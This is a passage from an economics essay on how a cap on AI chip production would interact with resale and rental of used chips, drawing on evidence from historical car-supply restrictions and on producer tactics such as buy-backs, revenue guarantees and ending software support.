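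Nvidia also agreed to spend more on future supplies. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia would be unlikely to do this if it expected to lose many sales to spare servers.

But Nvidia published all these figures on 17 November, before most of the reports of falling rents. Cloud companies order chips many months ahead, so a change in rents could take several quarters to affect Nvidia's revenue. 财联社 says only that cuts in orders could follow if rents keep falling, and 证券时报 reports worry about orders but no cancellations. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 percent on 1 December, which suggests that investors weren't expecting a sudden drop.

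So far, spare capacity has lowered some rents without visibly lowering sales of new chips. Under a cap, lower rents could affect demand for new chips much sooner if buyers were paying upfront for many years of high rents. A fall in expected long-term rents would then immediately reduce what new chips are worth to buyers, even if the cap still kept those chips scarce.

### What would hinder resale under a cap

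A cap would probably come with rules about who may own chips. The tracking in MIRI's draft agreement and the resale permits in Plan A would both make selling a used chip slower than it is today.

A delay costs money if the chip stands idle. A used H100 that sells for $18,500 earns about $12,000 a year after running costs, so three idle months would cost about $3,000, or about a sixth of its price. The owner would lose much less if they could keep running the chip until the permit arrived.

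Resale can continue even when it costs much more than paperwork would add. In Chen and colleagues' model, selling a used car costs about half of what the car is worth, yet people trade used cars about four-fifths as often as they would if selling cost nothing. Small obstacles to resale also add little to car makers' profit in the model. Even when selling a used car costs $20,000, their profit is about a third lower than it would be with no resale, and it barely changes as that cost falls to zero. If chips are at all similar, paperwork alone wouldn't protect producers from competition with used chips.

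A rule that shut out many buyers could lower used-chip prices more. Suppose three companies would pay $20,000, $17,000 and $12,000 for a used chip. In an auction, the first company wins by paying just over $17,000. If the regulator refuses to license that company, the second wins by paying just over $12,000. With so few large owners, losing even one bidder could lower the price a lot. The first buyer of a new chip would expect a lower resale price and pay less for the chip, so producers would bear part of the loss.

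Buyers also worry about hidden faults. An owner knows which chips have had errors and may sell those first. If one chip in five is worthless and buyers can't tell which, a chip worth $18,500 in good order is worth only $14,800 to them on average. Some owners of good chips will then keep them, which leaves a higher share of bad ones on the market. A warranty that passes to the next owner reduces this problem, so a maker that refuses to transfer it makes resale harder.

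Registering chips in order to control them might also make the legal market for used ones work better. An official record could prove that a chip wasn't stolen or smuggled and show how old it was. If the record also included repairs and past errors, buyers would have better information than most used-chip listings give them now.

The large cloud companies that own most old chips can rent them out instead of selling them. If a law made sales difficult but left rentals alone, smaller owners would probably rent out their chips too. Producers would then face almost as much competition from old chips as before.

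A regulator could also restrict rentals, as the new US rule on South-East Asian data centres does for Chinese companies. That would reduce the competition new chips face from old ones only if it left the old ones idle. If a rule shuts out only some customers, the owner looks for others, and the freed capacity can lower rents for everyone else.

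## What happened when the supply of cars was restricted?

No government has capped AI chip production, but several have restricted new cars. Cars are a useful comparison because they last for years, lose value as they age and have a large resale market. Registration records also show how many cars leave the road each year and at what age.

### How used-car prices affect scrapping

When new cars cost more, some buyers choose a used one instead, and used prices go up. Owners of old cars then have more reason to repair them. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982 when writing about fuel-economy rules. Those rules apply only to new cars and make them more expensive, which keeps less efficient old cars on the road longer.

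An owner usually decides whether to scrap a car after a crash or a breakdown. If a repair costs $2,500 and the repaired car would sell for $2,000, nobody will pay for the repair. If used prices rise until the car would sell for $3,000, the repair becomes worth paying for.

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how strongly scrapping responds to used car prices, using American registrations from 1999 to 2009. They used changes in gasoline prices to separate the effect of car prices from that of repair costs. Expensive gasoline makes an efficient car more valuable compared with an inefficient one of the same age, but it doesn't affect what a mechanic charges. They found that when a used car's price rises by 1 percent, the rate of scrapping falls by about 0.7 percent.

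This is a fairly weak response. Suppose owners scrap 10 percent of a group of old cars each year, so the cars last another ten years on average. If their price rises by 20 percent, the scrapping rate falls to 8.8 percent and the average remaining life rises to 11.4 years. To double the remaining life, the price would have to rise to about 2.7 times its old level, a much larger change than the estimate can reliably be used for.

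Jacobsen and van Benthem then simulated a tightening of American fuel-economy standards. New-car prices rose by $505 a year more than under the old standards, and used prices by about $103 a year. If owners had kept scrapping cars at the same rate, the new standards would have saved 7.1 billion gallons of gasoline by 2025. Because owners kept old cars longer, the standards saved only 6.2 billion gallons, 12.5 percent less. With a smaller, more even tightening, this effect reduced the savings by 14 to 16 percent.

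Part of that loss arose because prices rose most for large used cars, so owners kept more of the cars that burn the most fuel. The size of the loss also depended on how willing buyers were to accept an old car in place of a new one. In the main case, it rose to about 16 percent when the simulation made buyers 50 percent more willing and fell to about 7 percent when it made them 50 percent less willing.

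Even without a price increase, owners would keep using a chip that rents for more than it costs to run. A higher price would therefore extend its life mainly by making repairs worthwhile or discouraging replacement.

### The limits on Japanese cars

In April 1981, under pressure from the Reagan administration, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017) reports that the limit was 1.68 million cars a year for the first three years. It rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. Japan's trade minister had announced that the limits would end by March 1984 whatever happened, but they lasted until 1994. The United States stopped asking for them in 1985, and Japan kept them to avoid further trade disputes.

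The limits worked like a unit cap on one group of producers. Economists disagree about how soon the limits raised prices. *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (McElroy, Creamer and Workman 1985), a report for the US International Trade Commission, estimated how many cars Japan would have sold without the limits and how far prices must have risen to cut sales to the actual number. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes (1999) instead modeled the whole car market and asked what tax on Japanese cars would have produced the prices buyers actually paid. *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (Rysman 2009) reproduces their results.

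| Year | Price increase per Japanese car, McElroy and colleagues | Equivalent tax per car, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $185 | about zero |
| 1982 | $359 | about zero |
| 1983 | $831 | about zero |
| 1984 | $1,338 | $403 |
| 1985 | – | $361 |
| 1986 | – | $675 |
| 1987 | – | $1,558 |
| 1990 | – | $1,063 |

Berry and his co-authors had good reasons to expect a slow start. America was in a recession, and interest rates of almost 19 percent discouraged people from buying cars. The head of General Motors said Japanese companies had 500,000 unsold cars. Japan's trade ministry also based each company's allowance partly on its market share, so a company might fill its allowance in a bad year to protect its share for a better one. Chip makers could do the same if a regulator based their quotas on past output.

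The large effects after 1986 are harder to believe. Japanese exports were below the limit by then, and more than 400,000 cars below it by 1990, so the limit shouldn't have raised prices much. The yen had risen sharply after 1985, which raised the cost of Japanese cars in dollars, and the model's estimates may include some of that effect. The estimate for 1984 is also very uncertain, and the actual price increase that year could have been several hundred dollars larger.

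The evidence for a substantial price increase in 1984 is fairly good. From July 1983, American dealers had less than 30 days' supply of Japanese cars, when 50 to 60 days was normal. McElroy and colleagues describe showrooms where every Japanese car might come with wax for more than $150, fabric protection for $75 and rustproofing for more than $200. Through these extras, dealers collected some of the additional money buyers would pay because cars were scarce. Japanese manufacturers could probably have charged more, but they seem to have put keeping customers ahead of short-term profit.

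### Fewer cars, but better ones

Japanese manufacturers responded to the limits by sending more expensive cars. Subcompacts fell from 66.8 percent of four large Japanese makers' American sales in 1980 to 48.4 percent in 1984. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found that the cars themselves also improved substantially. They became heavier and more powerful, and features such as air conditioning became standard.

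*Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra 1993) explains why a limit on the number of cars has this effect. Each car uses up one place in the allowance, whatever the car is worth, so the limit in effect adds the same amount to the cost of every car. Suppose a basic car costs $5,000 and a better one $8,000, which is 60 percent more. If a place in the allowance is worth $1,000, the full costs become $6,000 and $9,000, and the better car costs only 50 percent more. Manufacturers therefore add features they would otherwise have left out. Feenstra estimates that between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading was wasted, because buyers valued the extras less than they cost.

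More than half of the rise in Japanese car prices came from the upgrading. According to Macmillan's *Prices of Japanese Car Imports*, a chart from an economics textbook, the average price rose from $5,150 in 1980 to $8,050 in 1985. Of that $2,900 increase, $1,650 paid for better cars, $1,100 was extra profit from the limits, and $150 would have occurred without them. Feenstra estimated what would have happened without the limits by using the prices of Japanese compact trucks, which the limits didn't cover, as he explains in *Product Variety Trade and Growth*.

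This is the best real example of what a unit cap on AI chips might do. Chip makers could improve each unit much more than car makers did, because they can double a chip's performance in a few years, while air conditioning and a bigger engine didn't let a Japanese car carry more people.

### Who profited from the limits

Japanese car makers seem to have gained. Ries (1993), in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, studied the share prices of seven Japanese car makers and 69 of their suppliers. Their movements suggested that the limits would raise the profits of passenger car makers. Only some suppliers appeared to share the gain, mainly large ones and those that made specialised parts. If chips are similar, TSMC and the memory makers would be well placed to claim a share of any extra profit, since Nvidia can't easily replace them.

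The estimates by McElroy and colleagues show why the car makers could gain despite selling a million fewer cars. In 1984 they sold 1.95 million cars at an average of $9,300. Without the limits, they would have sold 2.95 million at $7,962. The higher price brought in about an extra $2.6 billion on the cars they did sell. They lost the profit on the other million, but this would have outweighed the gain only if they had been making more than $2,600 on each car, which is a third of its price and far more than most manufacturers of small cars earn.

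A producer with high margins, like Nvidia, has more to lose from each sale it can't make. If Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 that costs $10,000 to supply, and a cap removes a third of its sales, it has to raise its price by $15,000, or 37.5 percent, to earn the same profit. The Japanese car makers lost a third of their sales in 1984, and a 17 percent price increase was more than enough to make up for it.

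Companies outside the limits gained too. Atsumi reports an estimate by Elias Dinopoulos and Mordechai Kreinin that European car makers' price increases in America cost the United States $3.4 billion in 1984, more than the $2.4 billion that went to Japan. Berry and his co-authors put the gain to American car makers at about $10 billion, with a standard error of about $7 billion, so the true figure could be far smaller.

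The textbook's companion chart, Macmillan's *Prices of American Small Cars*, shows that the price of American small cars rose 43 percent between 1979 and 1981. This is poor evidence for the effect of the limits, which began only in April 1981. McElroy and colleagues estimate that the limits added $78 to the price of an American car that year, and $659 by 1984.

The limits applied only to exports, so Japanese companies also got around them by making cars in the United States. Honda began production in Ohio in 1982, and Nissan and Toyota soon opened US plants too. By 1993, Japanese companies were making more cars in the United States than they exported there. A worldwide chip cap would prevent this, but a cap that left out one country capable of making chips would give producers a reason to build there.

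### Did old cars take back the gain?

Used-car prices in the United States rose by 81 percent from 1981 to 1984, compared with 24 percent from 1976 to 1980. New-car prices rose by only about 12 percent between the spring of 1981 and the end of 1984. McElroy and colleagues think the limits explain part of the rise in used-car prices, because some people who couldn't find or afford a new Japanese car bought a used one. They don't estimate how large that part was.

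The limits probably had only a small effect on used car prices. Most people who didn't get a Japanese car bought an American or European one instead, so the limits barely reduced the total number of new cars. McElroy and colleagues estimate that Americans bought about 613,000 fewer new cars over the four years than they would have without the limits. That was around half a percent of the more than 100 million cars on American roads at the time. Cheaper gasoline and the economic recovery of 1983 probably did more to raise used prices.

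American cars were getting older in the early 1980s, but they had been since the early 1970s, and the recession gave people another reason to put off buying. Japanese makers profited from the limits while used cars became more valuable, but the limits didn't create a large extra stock of old cars for those makers to compete with. This is good evidence that a supply limit can raise producers' profits, but weak evidence about what happens when old products last much longer.

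### Singapore's ten-year certificates

Singapore has limited cars more strictly than any large country. Since 1990, anyone putting a new car on the road there has had to buy a ten-year certificate at a government auction. The system is a stock cap because the government issues new certificates mainly to replace those of cars that leave the road, and since 2018 it has allowed almost no growth in the number of cars.

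An owner who wants to keep a car beyond ten years pays roughly the recent average auction price of a certificate for another ten years, or half as much for five. A replacement car would also need a certificate, so a high certificate price isn't a reason to keep the old car. The owner is choosing between paying for a new car and making do with the old one.

Taxes have usually pushed owners towards scrapping their cars rather than renewing the certificate. Owners who took a car off the road within its first ten years could get back part of the registration tax, but they lost this refund if they renewed. Many working cars therefore left Singapore's roads at about ten years old, and some were exported. In the United States, by contrast, Jacobsen and van Benthem's scrapping rates imply that about four in five cars are still registered at that age. Scarcity didn't make cars last longer in Singapore,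 because each car's legal permission to be on the road had an expiry date.

Singapore's government collects most of the scarcity value. In October 2023, a certificate for a larger car cost about S$150,000, far more than it costs to import most cars. Suppose buyers would pay $130,000 for ten years' use of a car that dealers can supply for $30,000. Competition keeps the dealers' price near $30,000, so buyers bid the certificate up to about $100,000. Manufacturers almost certainly don't gain from this system, because they earn no more per car than they would without the quota and sell fewer cars.

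A regulator could auction permits for AI chips in the same way, but it might collect less. Nvidia has fewer strong rivals than a car maker selling in Singapore, so it could probably keep more of the scarcity value.

### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

The most recent shortage of cars came from a shortage of ordinary computer chips. Car makers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and by the time they wanted the chips again, chip makers had committed their production capacity to electronics companies. Americans bought about 17 million new cars and light trucks in 2019, about 15 million in 2021 and fewer than 14 million in 2022.

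In January 2022, used vehicles in the United States cost about 40 percent more than a year earlier, and new ones about 12 percent more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. S&P Global Mobility found that the average age of vehicles on American roads rose from about 12.1 years in 2021 to 12.5 in 2023. The average age had already been rising for decades, so the shortage can explain only part of this increase.

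Jacobsen and van Benthem's estimate implies that if used prices rise by 40 percent, scrapping should fall by about 21 percent. If owners normally scrap 12 million vehicles a year, they would keep about 2.5 million of them, which is close to the number of new vehicles missing in each of those years. This is a rough calculation, because the estimate comes from smaller price changes. But it shows that when the stock of old goods is very large, small changes in scrapping can replace a lot of new production.

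Car makers still did well. General Motors sold 2.2 million vehicles in the United States in 2021, down from 2.9 million in 2019, but its adjusted operating profit rose from $8.4 billion to $14.3 billion. Its margin rose from about 6 percent to 11 percent. The company offered fewer discounts and saved its scarce chips for the most profitable models, such as large pickup trucks.

Two things besides higher car prices contributed to that increase. A strike had cost General Motors more than $3 billion in 2019, and its finance arm earned about $3 billion more than before, partly because the cars it had leased to customers were worth more when they came back. Apart from those two things, the company made about the same profit as before, from far fewer vehicles. As a lessor, it was in Google's position, because it owned used goods that the shortage had made more valuable.

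Demand was also unusually strong. Interest rates were low, and American households had received large payments from the government. By December 2022, with higher interest rates and more new cars on sale, used prices were almost 9 percent lower than a year before. So car makers gained while people kept their old cars longer, but only over about two years, and we don't know whether those gains would have lasted through a decade of restricted supply.

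### Why chips may behave differently

A ten-year-old car can still do nearly everything a new one does. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a new AI chip will be about a hundred times as fast as one made ten years earlier. Old chips would therefore be much weaker competitors than old cars are, at least under a unit cap.

The stock of cars was also old before any of these restrictions began. Jacobsen and van Benthem report that 94 percent of American vehicles were more than a year old. By comparison, only about a third of the world's AI computing power was that old at the end of 2025. Many American cars are close to being scrapped in any given year, so higher prices can keep millions of them on the road almost at once. Because AI chips are newer, a cap would prevent little scrapping in its first years.

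Millions of households own cars, and no single household can influence the price of a new one. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are large enough for Nvidia to notice if one of them delays an order. They could also rent their old chips to Nvidia's other customers, whereas most households that keep an old car only drive it themselves.

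## What could producers do about used chips?

Nvidia can't stop a cloud company from renting out an H100 it has already paid for. But it could try to collect part of the rent, buy the chip back, make it obsolete sooner or stop supporting it. Karp and Perloff list renting, buy-backs and planned obsolescence among the ways a seller can convince buyers that it won't undercut itself. They count launching new products too soon as a kind of planned obsolescence. Chip makers already do some of these things, mostly for reasons that have little to do with used chips.

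### Renting chips out instead of selling them

A company that rents out its machines has no reason to undercut itself, because making too many would reduce its income from all of them. It also decides when an old machine leaves the market. Michael Waldman argued in *Eliminating the Market for Secondhand Goods* (1997) that a monopolist might lease for this control alone. If cheap used machines limit what it can charge for new ones, it can scrap the old ones when their leases end.

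Google could scrap its old TPUs but doesn't seem to. Amin Vahdat, a Google vice president, said in 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were still fully used. Scrapping them would partly help Nvidia, because some customers would switch to its chips. Google has also begun to move away from only renting out TPUs. Broadcom, which helps design them, said in December 2025 that it was supplying racks of TPUs to Anthropic.

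Nvidia mostly sells its chips, but it has rented some back. In 2025 it agreed to pay Lambda, a small cloud company, about $1.3 billion to rent 10,000 chips for four years, according to Tom's Hardware, though RCR Wireless (2025) gives the term as five years. Over four years, that comes to about $3.70 an hour per chip. A separate $200 million deal covered another 8,000 chips, probably older ones. A copy of Nvidia's accounts on Boardroom Alpha shows that its multi-year agreements to buy cloud services had roughly doubled to $26 billion by that autumn. Nvidia needs computing power for its own research, so these deals don't look like an attempt to keep old chips from other customers. The 18,000 chips at Lambda are also a tiny fraction of the many millions in use.

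A cap could make renting out chips more attractive to Nvidia if buyers doubted that the cap would last. Those buyers would want a higher return, so they would pay much less for a long-lived chip. If Nvidia was more confident than its customers, it would do better to keep the chip and rent it out. But it would then need data centres, wait years for money it now gets at once, and compete directly with the cloud companies that buy most of its chips.

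### Guaranteeing what a chip will earn

In July 2026 Nvidia introduced a contract that combines selling with some of the benefits of renting. Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company as usual, guarantees the company a minimum income from them, and takes a share of any income above that minimum. The first two customers, Sharon AI and Firmus, planned to install up to 210,000 chips together.

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives an example for the GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip. Nvidia guarantees the cloud company $3.68 an hour in the first year, and the cloud company finds customers at $6.75. If Nvidia's share of the $3.07 difference is 40 percent, Nvidia gets $1.23 and the cloud company keeps $5.52. These figures are illustrative, because Nvidia hasn't disclosed the real percentages. The guarantee typically lasts six years, at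 prices agreed in advance. If the market price falls below the guaranteed price, the cloud company can make Nvidia rent the chips.

The main purpose of Nvidia's guarantee is to help smaller cloud companies borrow. Lenders usually want a five-year contract backed by a technology giant, which few small companies can get, but they will accept Nvidia's guarantee instead. Nvidia also wants more customers besides the giants, because the giants are designing their own chips.

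Such a guarantee can also solve part of Coase's problem. In the two-year example, a company that has sold 50 machines goes on to make 25 more, which lowers the value of a year's use from $50 to $25. If the company has promised to compensate the first buyers for any fall below $50, one more machine would sell for $49 but cost it $50 in compensation, $1 for each machine already sold. The company therefore makes no more, and buyers who understand this pay the full $100 at the start. It earns $5,000, as much as with full commitment. If it promises to cover only half of the loss, it makes about 12 more machines and earns about $4,840, compared with $4,375 with no promise.

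Nvidia has guaranteed enough to face some of this pressure. Until April 2032, it must buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, under a $6.3 billion agreement from 2025. By late August 2026 it had made $36 billion of commitments under the July programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. All its support for smaller cloud companies totals more than $170 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, or about one and a half times its latest quarterly revenue. But if H100 rents collapsed, Nvidia would owe nothing to most owners of those chips.

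Under a cap, the revenue share would be worth more to Nvidia. If scarcity raised the GB300's rent to $10.00 in the example, Nvidia's share would rise from $1.23 to $2.53 an hour. The guarantee would be worth less to cloud companies, because they could easily find customers. Even without a cap, Nishball and colleagues estimate that a company renting out chips on one-year contracts earns 40.7 percent a year if it doesn't need the guarantee and 25.4 percent with it. But with a limited number of chips to sell, Nvidia could probably require buyers to share the rent.

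Some customers already found the terms too restrictive. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia limited who could rent the chips and preferred several small AI companies to one large tenant. Nvidia staff worried about competition law. The company replied that the programme was still in place and evolving.

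In November, Nvidia reportedly told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies from outside China. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) links this to American pressure over Chinese access to chips. Neither set of rules seems aimed at used chips, but both show that Nvidia can influence how customers use chips it no longer owns.

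### Buying old chips back

Nvidia doesn't seem to have a large public scheme for buying back AI chips. If producers bought old chips and destroyed them, the remaining chips would rent for more, but whether producers gained would depend on how tight the cap was.

In the earlier model with a cap of 10 chips a year, chips that last eight years rent for 20 a year each, and producers make a total profit of 1,200 a year. If producers buy back and scrap every chip at five years old, only 50 chips are in use, and each rents for 50 a year. An owner who gives up three more years of use will want 150 for the chip. Buyers expect this payment, so they pay 400 for a new chip, with 250 covering five years' rent and 150 covering the buy-back. After paying the 150 and the 40 it costs to make the chip, a producer keeps 210 per chip, which raises total profit to 2,100 a year.

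With a cap of five chips a year, the same buy-back scheme would cut profit from 2,200 to 1,675, because chips are already scarce and scrapping them would lose more rent than it gained. Producers would therefore want buy-backs mainly under a loose cap.

Chips sold before the scheme began would be much more expensive to remove, because their buyers didn't pay extra for a buy-back. Buying a million used H100s at $18,500 each would cost $18.5 billion, and owners would ask for more once they learned of the producers' plan. If Nvidia paid for this alone, AMD and Google would also benefit from the higher prices. The companies could split the cost, but an agreement among competitors to destroy old products would be hard to defend in court unless the law that set the cap allowed it.

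A trade-in can also serve as a discount for existing customers, as Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole explained in *Upgrades, Tradeins, and Buybacks* (1998). Suppose a company with no chips would pay $40,000 for a new one, while an H100 owner would pay only $25,000 to upgrade. A $15,000 trade-in credit lets the producer sell to both without lowering the price for the new customer. Under a tight cap, the producer could sell every chip at $40,000 and wouldn't need the discount. But a rule that required owners to scrap an old chip for each new one would make trade-ins routine.

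### Making old chips obsolete sooner

In Bulow's model, a monopolist makes goods that wear out too soon, so that fewer old ones are left to hold down the price of new ones. Companies with rivals have mixed incentives, because a longer-lasting product can also take future sales from a competitor. But Bulow found that these companies could generally gain by agreeing to make their products less durable.

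Waldman applied similar reasoning to new models in *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision* (1996). Suppose 100 customers could each resell a chip for $40 if no new model came out. A new model would cut the resale price to $20 and earn its maker $1,500 after development costs. Once the maker has been paid for the old chips, it profits by launching the new model. But the first buyers expect the launch, so they pay $20 less per chip, or $2,000 less in all. The maker ends up $500 worse off than if it could have promised to wait.

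Nvidia's new chips quickly make its old ones obsolete. Nvidia says its Rubin chips cut the cost of running a model to as little as a tenth of the cost on Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal's *Some Nvidia Customers Are OK With Older Chips* reported the company's claim that a later version, Rubin Ultra, would offer 14 times Blackwell's performance. These are a seller's best cases, but even much smaller gains would lower what customers pay for older chips. Competition is enough to explain this pace, even if Nvidia has no plan against used chips, because AMD or Google could overtake it if it slowed down.

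A cap would change which improvements are worth making. In this example with invented numbers, customers pay $40,000 for the computing power of one basic chip, and the faster chip costs more than twice as much to produce as the basic one because large packages are hard to make.

| Chip | Price | Cost | Profit per chip | Profit per unit of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
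| Twice as fast | $80,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 | $27,500 |
| Same speed, more memory | $46,000 | $12,000 | $34,000 | $34,000 |

Under a unit cap, the producer maximizes profit per chip, so it makes the faster one. With no cap, it wouldn't make that chip, because two basic chips do the same work and cost only $20,000. Limits on Japanese cars similarly led to better-equipped cars.

Under a performance-weighted cap, the faster chip uses twice as much of the allowance and earns less per unit of allowance, so the producer makes the chip with more memory instead. The producer would still make a faster chip if the design lowered the cost of each unit of computing power, but it would get no reward for speed itself.

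Under a unit cap, a producer can both earn more and make its old chips obsolete by improving its new ones. Under a performance-weighted cap, new chips would make old ones obsolete more slowly, so a producer that wanted to weaken old chips would have more reason to do it through software or by limiting repairs.

### Ending support and limiting licences

The V100 was about eight years old when Nvidia dropped it from new versions of CUDA. Older versions still run on it, and Nvidia planned to provide security fixes until 2028. Supporting an old chip takes engineers and testing, and used V100s are now very cheap, so cost is a good enough explanation for dropping it.

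An attempt to weaken resale would probably look different. Nvidia might stop supporting the A100 or H100 while many customers were still renting them, or let a chip's first owner use Nvidia's software for free but charge the second. Similarly, the software licences for Cisco's networking equipment generally don't pass to the next owner, so someone who buys a used device may have to pay Cisco for a new licence.

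Nvidia's licence for its gaming cards has restricted their use in data centres since 2017, but that mainly protects sales of its more expensive chips. Nvidia also sells a package of business software at a list price of $4,500 a year per chip. A second owner who needs the package may have to buy it again, which would take more than a third of what a used H100 earns after running costs. But Nvidia's CUDA software is free, and many cloud customers don't need the paid package.

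In the long run, ending support for old chips could raise profits as much as buying them back. In the model with a cap of 10 a year, producers would earn the same 2,100 if eight-year chips stopped being useful after five years, because buyers would pay only for those five years. But owners of chips already sold would bear the loss if support ended, whereas a buy-back would compensate them.

The owners would resist this. The largest cloud companies have enough engineers to maintain old software themselves, and a cap would make that worth paying for. They could also order more of their next chips from AMD or use more of the chips they design themselves.

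Withholding repairs would work more slowly, because only broken chips need them. If 4 percent failed each year, 82 percent would still be working after five years without repairs. Withholding repairs could also lead to lawsuits. Kodak lost a case over its refusal to sell parts to independent companies that repaired its copiers, after the US Supreme Court allowed it to go to trial in 1992.

Rules enforcing a cap could give producers a more powerful tool against used chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discuss chips that need a renewable licence to keep working at full performance. If a regulator let manufacturers issue those licences, a manufacturer could refuse to renew them for old chips. The regulator could prevent this by issuing the licences itself.

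### Limits from earlier monopoly cases

American courts have dealt with companies that refused to sell their machines. United Shoe Machinery, which supplied most of the machines in American shoe factories, offered its most important ones only on ten-year leases. Customers had to use these machines at full capacity whenever they had suitable work, and paid less to return one if they replaced it with another United machine. The leases included repairs, which left little business for independent repairers.

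In 1953 Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled that United had illegally monopolised the market. He limited leases to five years, ended the full-capacity rule and made United charge separately for repairs. If United offered a machine for lease, it also had to offer it for sale, on terms that didn't make buying much less attractive than leasing. Sales would let a second-hand market develop and compete with United. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1954. Some economists have since defended the leases, arguing that they gave United a good reason to keep its customers' machines working.

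IBM settled a similar case in 1956. It had leased out its punched-card tabulating machines and refused to sell them. The settlement, a court-enforceable consent decree, required IBM to sell its machines on terms comparable to its leases and to supply parts to owners and independent repairers. It also restricted IBM's power to take back used machines. In the 1960s leasing companies bought IBM computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged, much as cloud companies now rent out old Nvidia chips.

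Neither case made leasing itself illegal. Both concerned dominant companies that refused to sell, so Google can probably rent out its TPUs with little legal risk while Nvidia remains much larger. Nvidia would face more risk if it stopped selling its chips. A cap might make courts even stricter, because rivals couldn't expand to serve customers who disliked Nvidia's terms.

Nvidia also couldn't use US patents to prevent resale. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, which had tried to use its patents to control the reuse of printer cartridges it had sold. Selling an item ends the company's patent rights over that item, though contracts and software licences can still restrict the buyer.

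### Why producers want old chips to hold their value

Nvidia spent much of 2026 arguing that its old chips were worth keeping. Huang wrote that A100s would remain usable from 2020 through 2029, and that CUDA would keep improving the A100, H100 and Blackwell generations throughout their lives. Benzinga's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips* describes this as a change from a simpler message to upgrade whenever a faster chip came out. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned as chief executive by mid-November. His successor will therefore decide whether to keep those promises.

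The new message is aimed partly at lenders. A lender that expects old chips to sell for a good price also expects to recover more if the borrower fails, so it may charge less interest. CoreWeave paid about 5.9 percent on a loan backed by a contract with Meta and about 10 percent on debt without such backing. A cloud company that borrows $30,000 towards a $40,000 chip and repays it over five years pays about $7,100 a year at the lower rate and $7,900 at the higher. The total difference is about a tenth of the chip's price. Confidence in resale prices wouldn't save as much as Meta's backing, but any saving would leave the buyer more to spend on chips.

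In the essay announcing its financing platform with six investment firms, Nvidia says it may guarantee part of the chips' later value, up to 25 percent of a project. If Nvidia weakened the resale market, it would have to pay more under those guarantees. Nvidia also cites software updates and a wide choice of future customers as reasons for lenders to expect high resale prices.

A cap that kept chips useful for longer would make these promises more important. If buyers thought Nvidia would make chips useless after three years, they would pay nothing for the years after that. This would lower the price of the chip in the first section's example by about $1,200 if rental income falls by 30 percent a year, and by about $11,600 if it falls by 10 percent.

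Nvidia would be more tempted to withdraw support from chips it sold before the cap, because it has already been paid for them. In theory, it could do this and promise to support new chips for longer. But the same few companies own most of the old chips and buy most of the new ones, so they would have good reason to doubt the promise.
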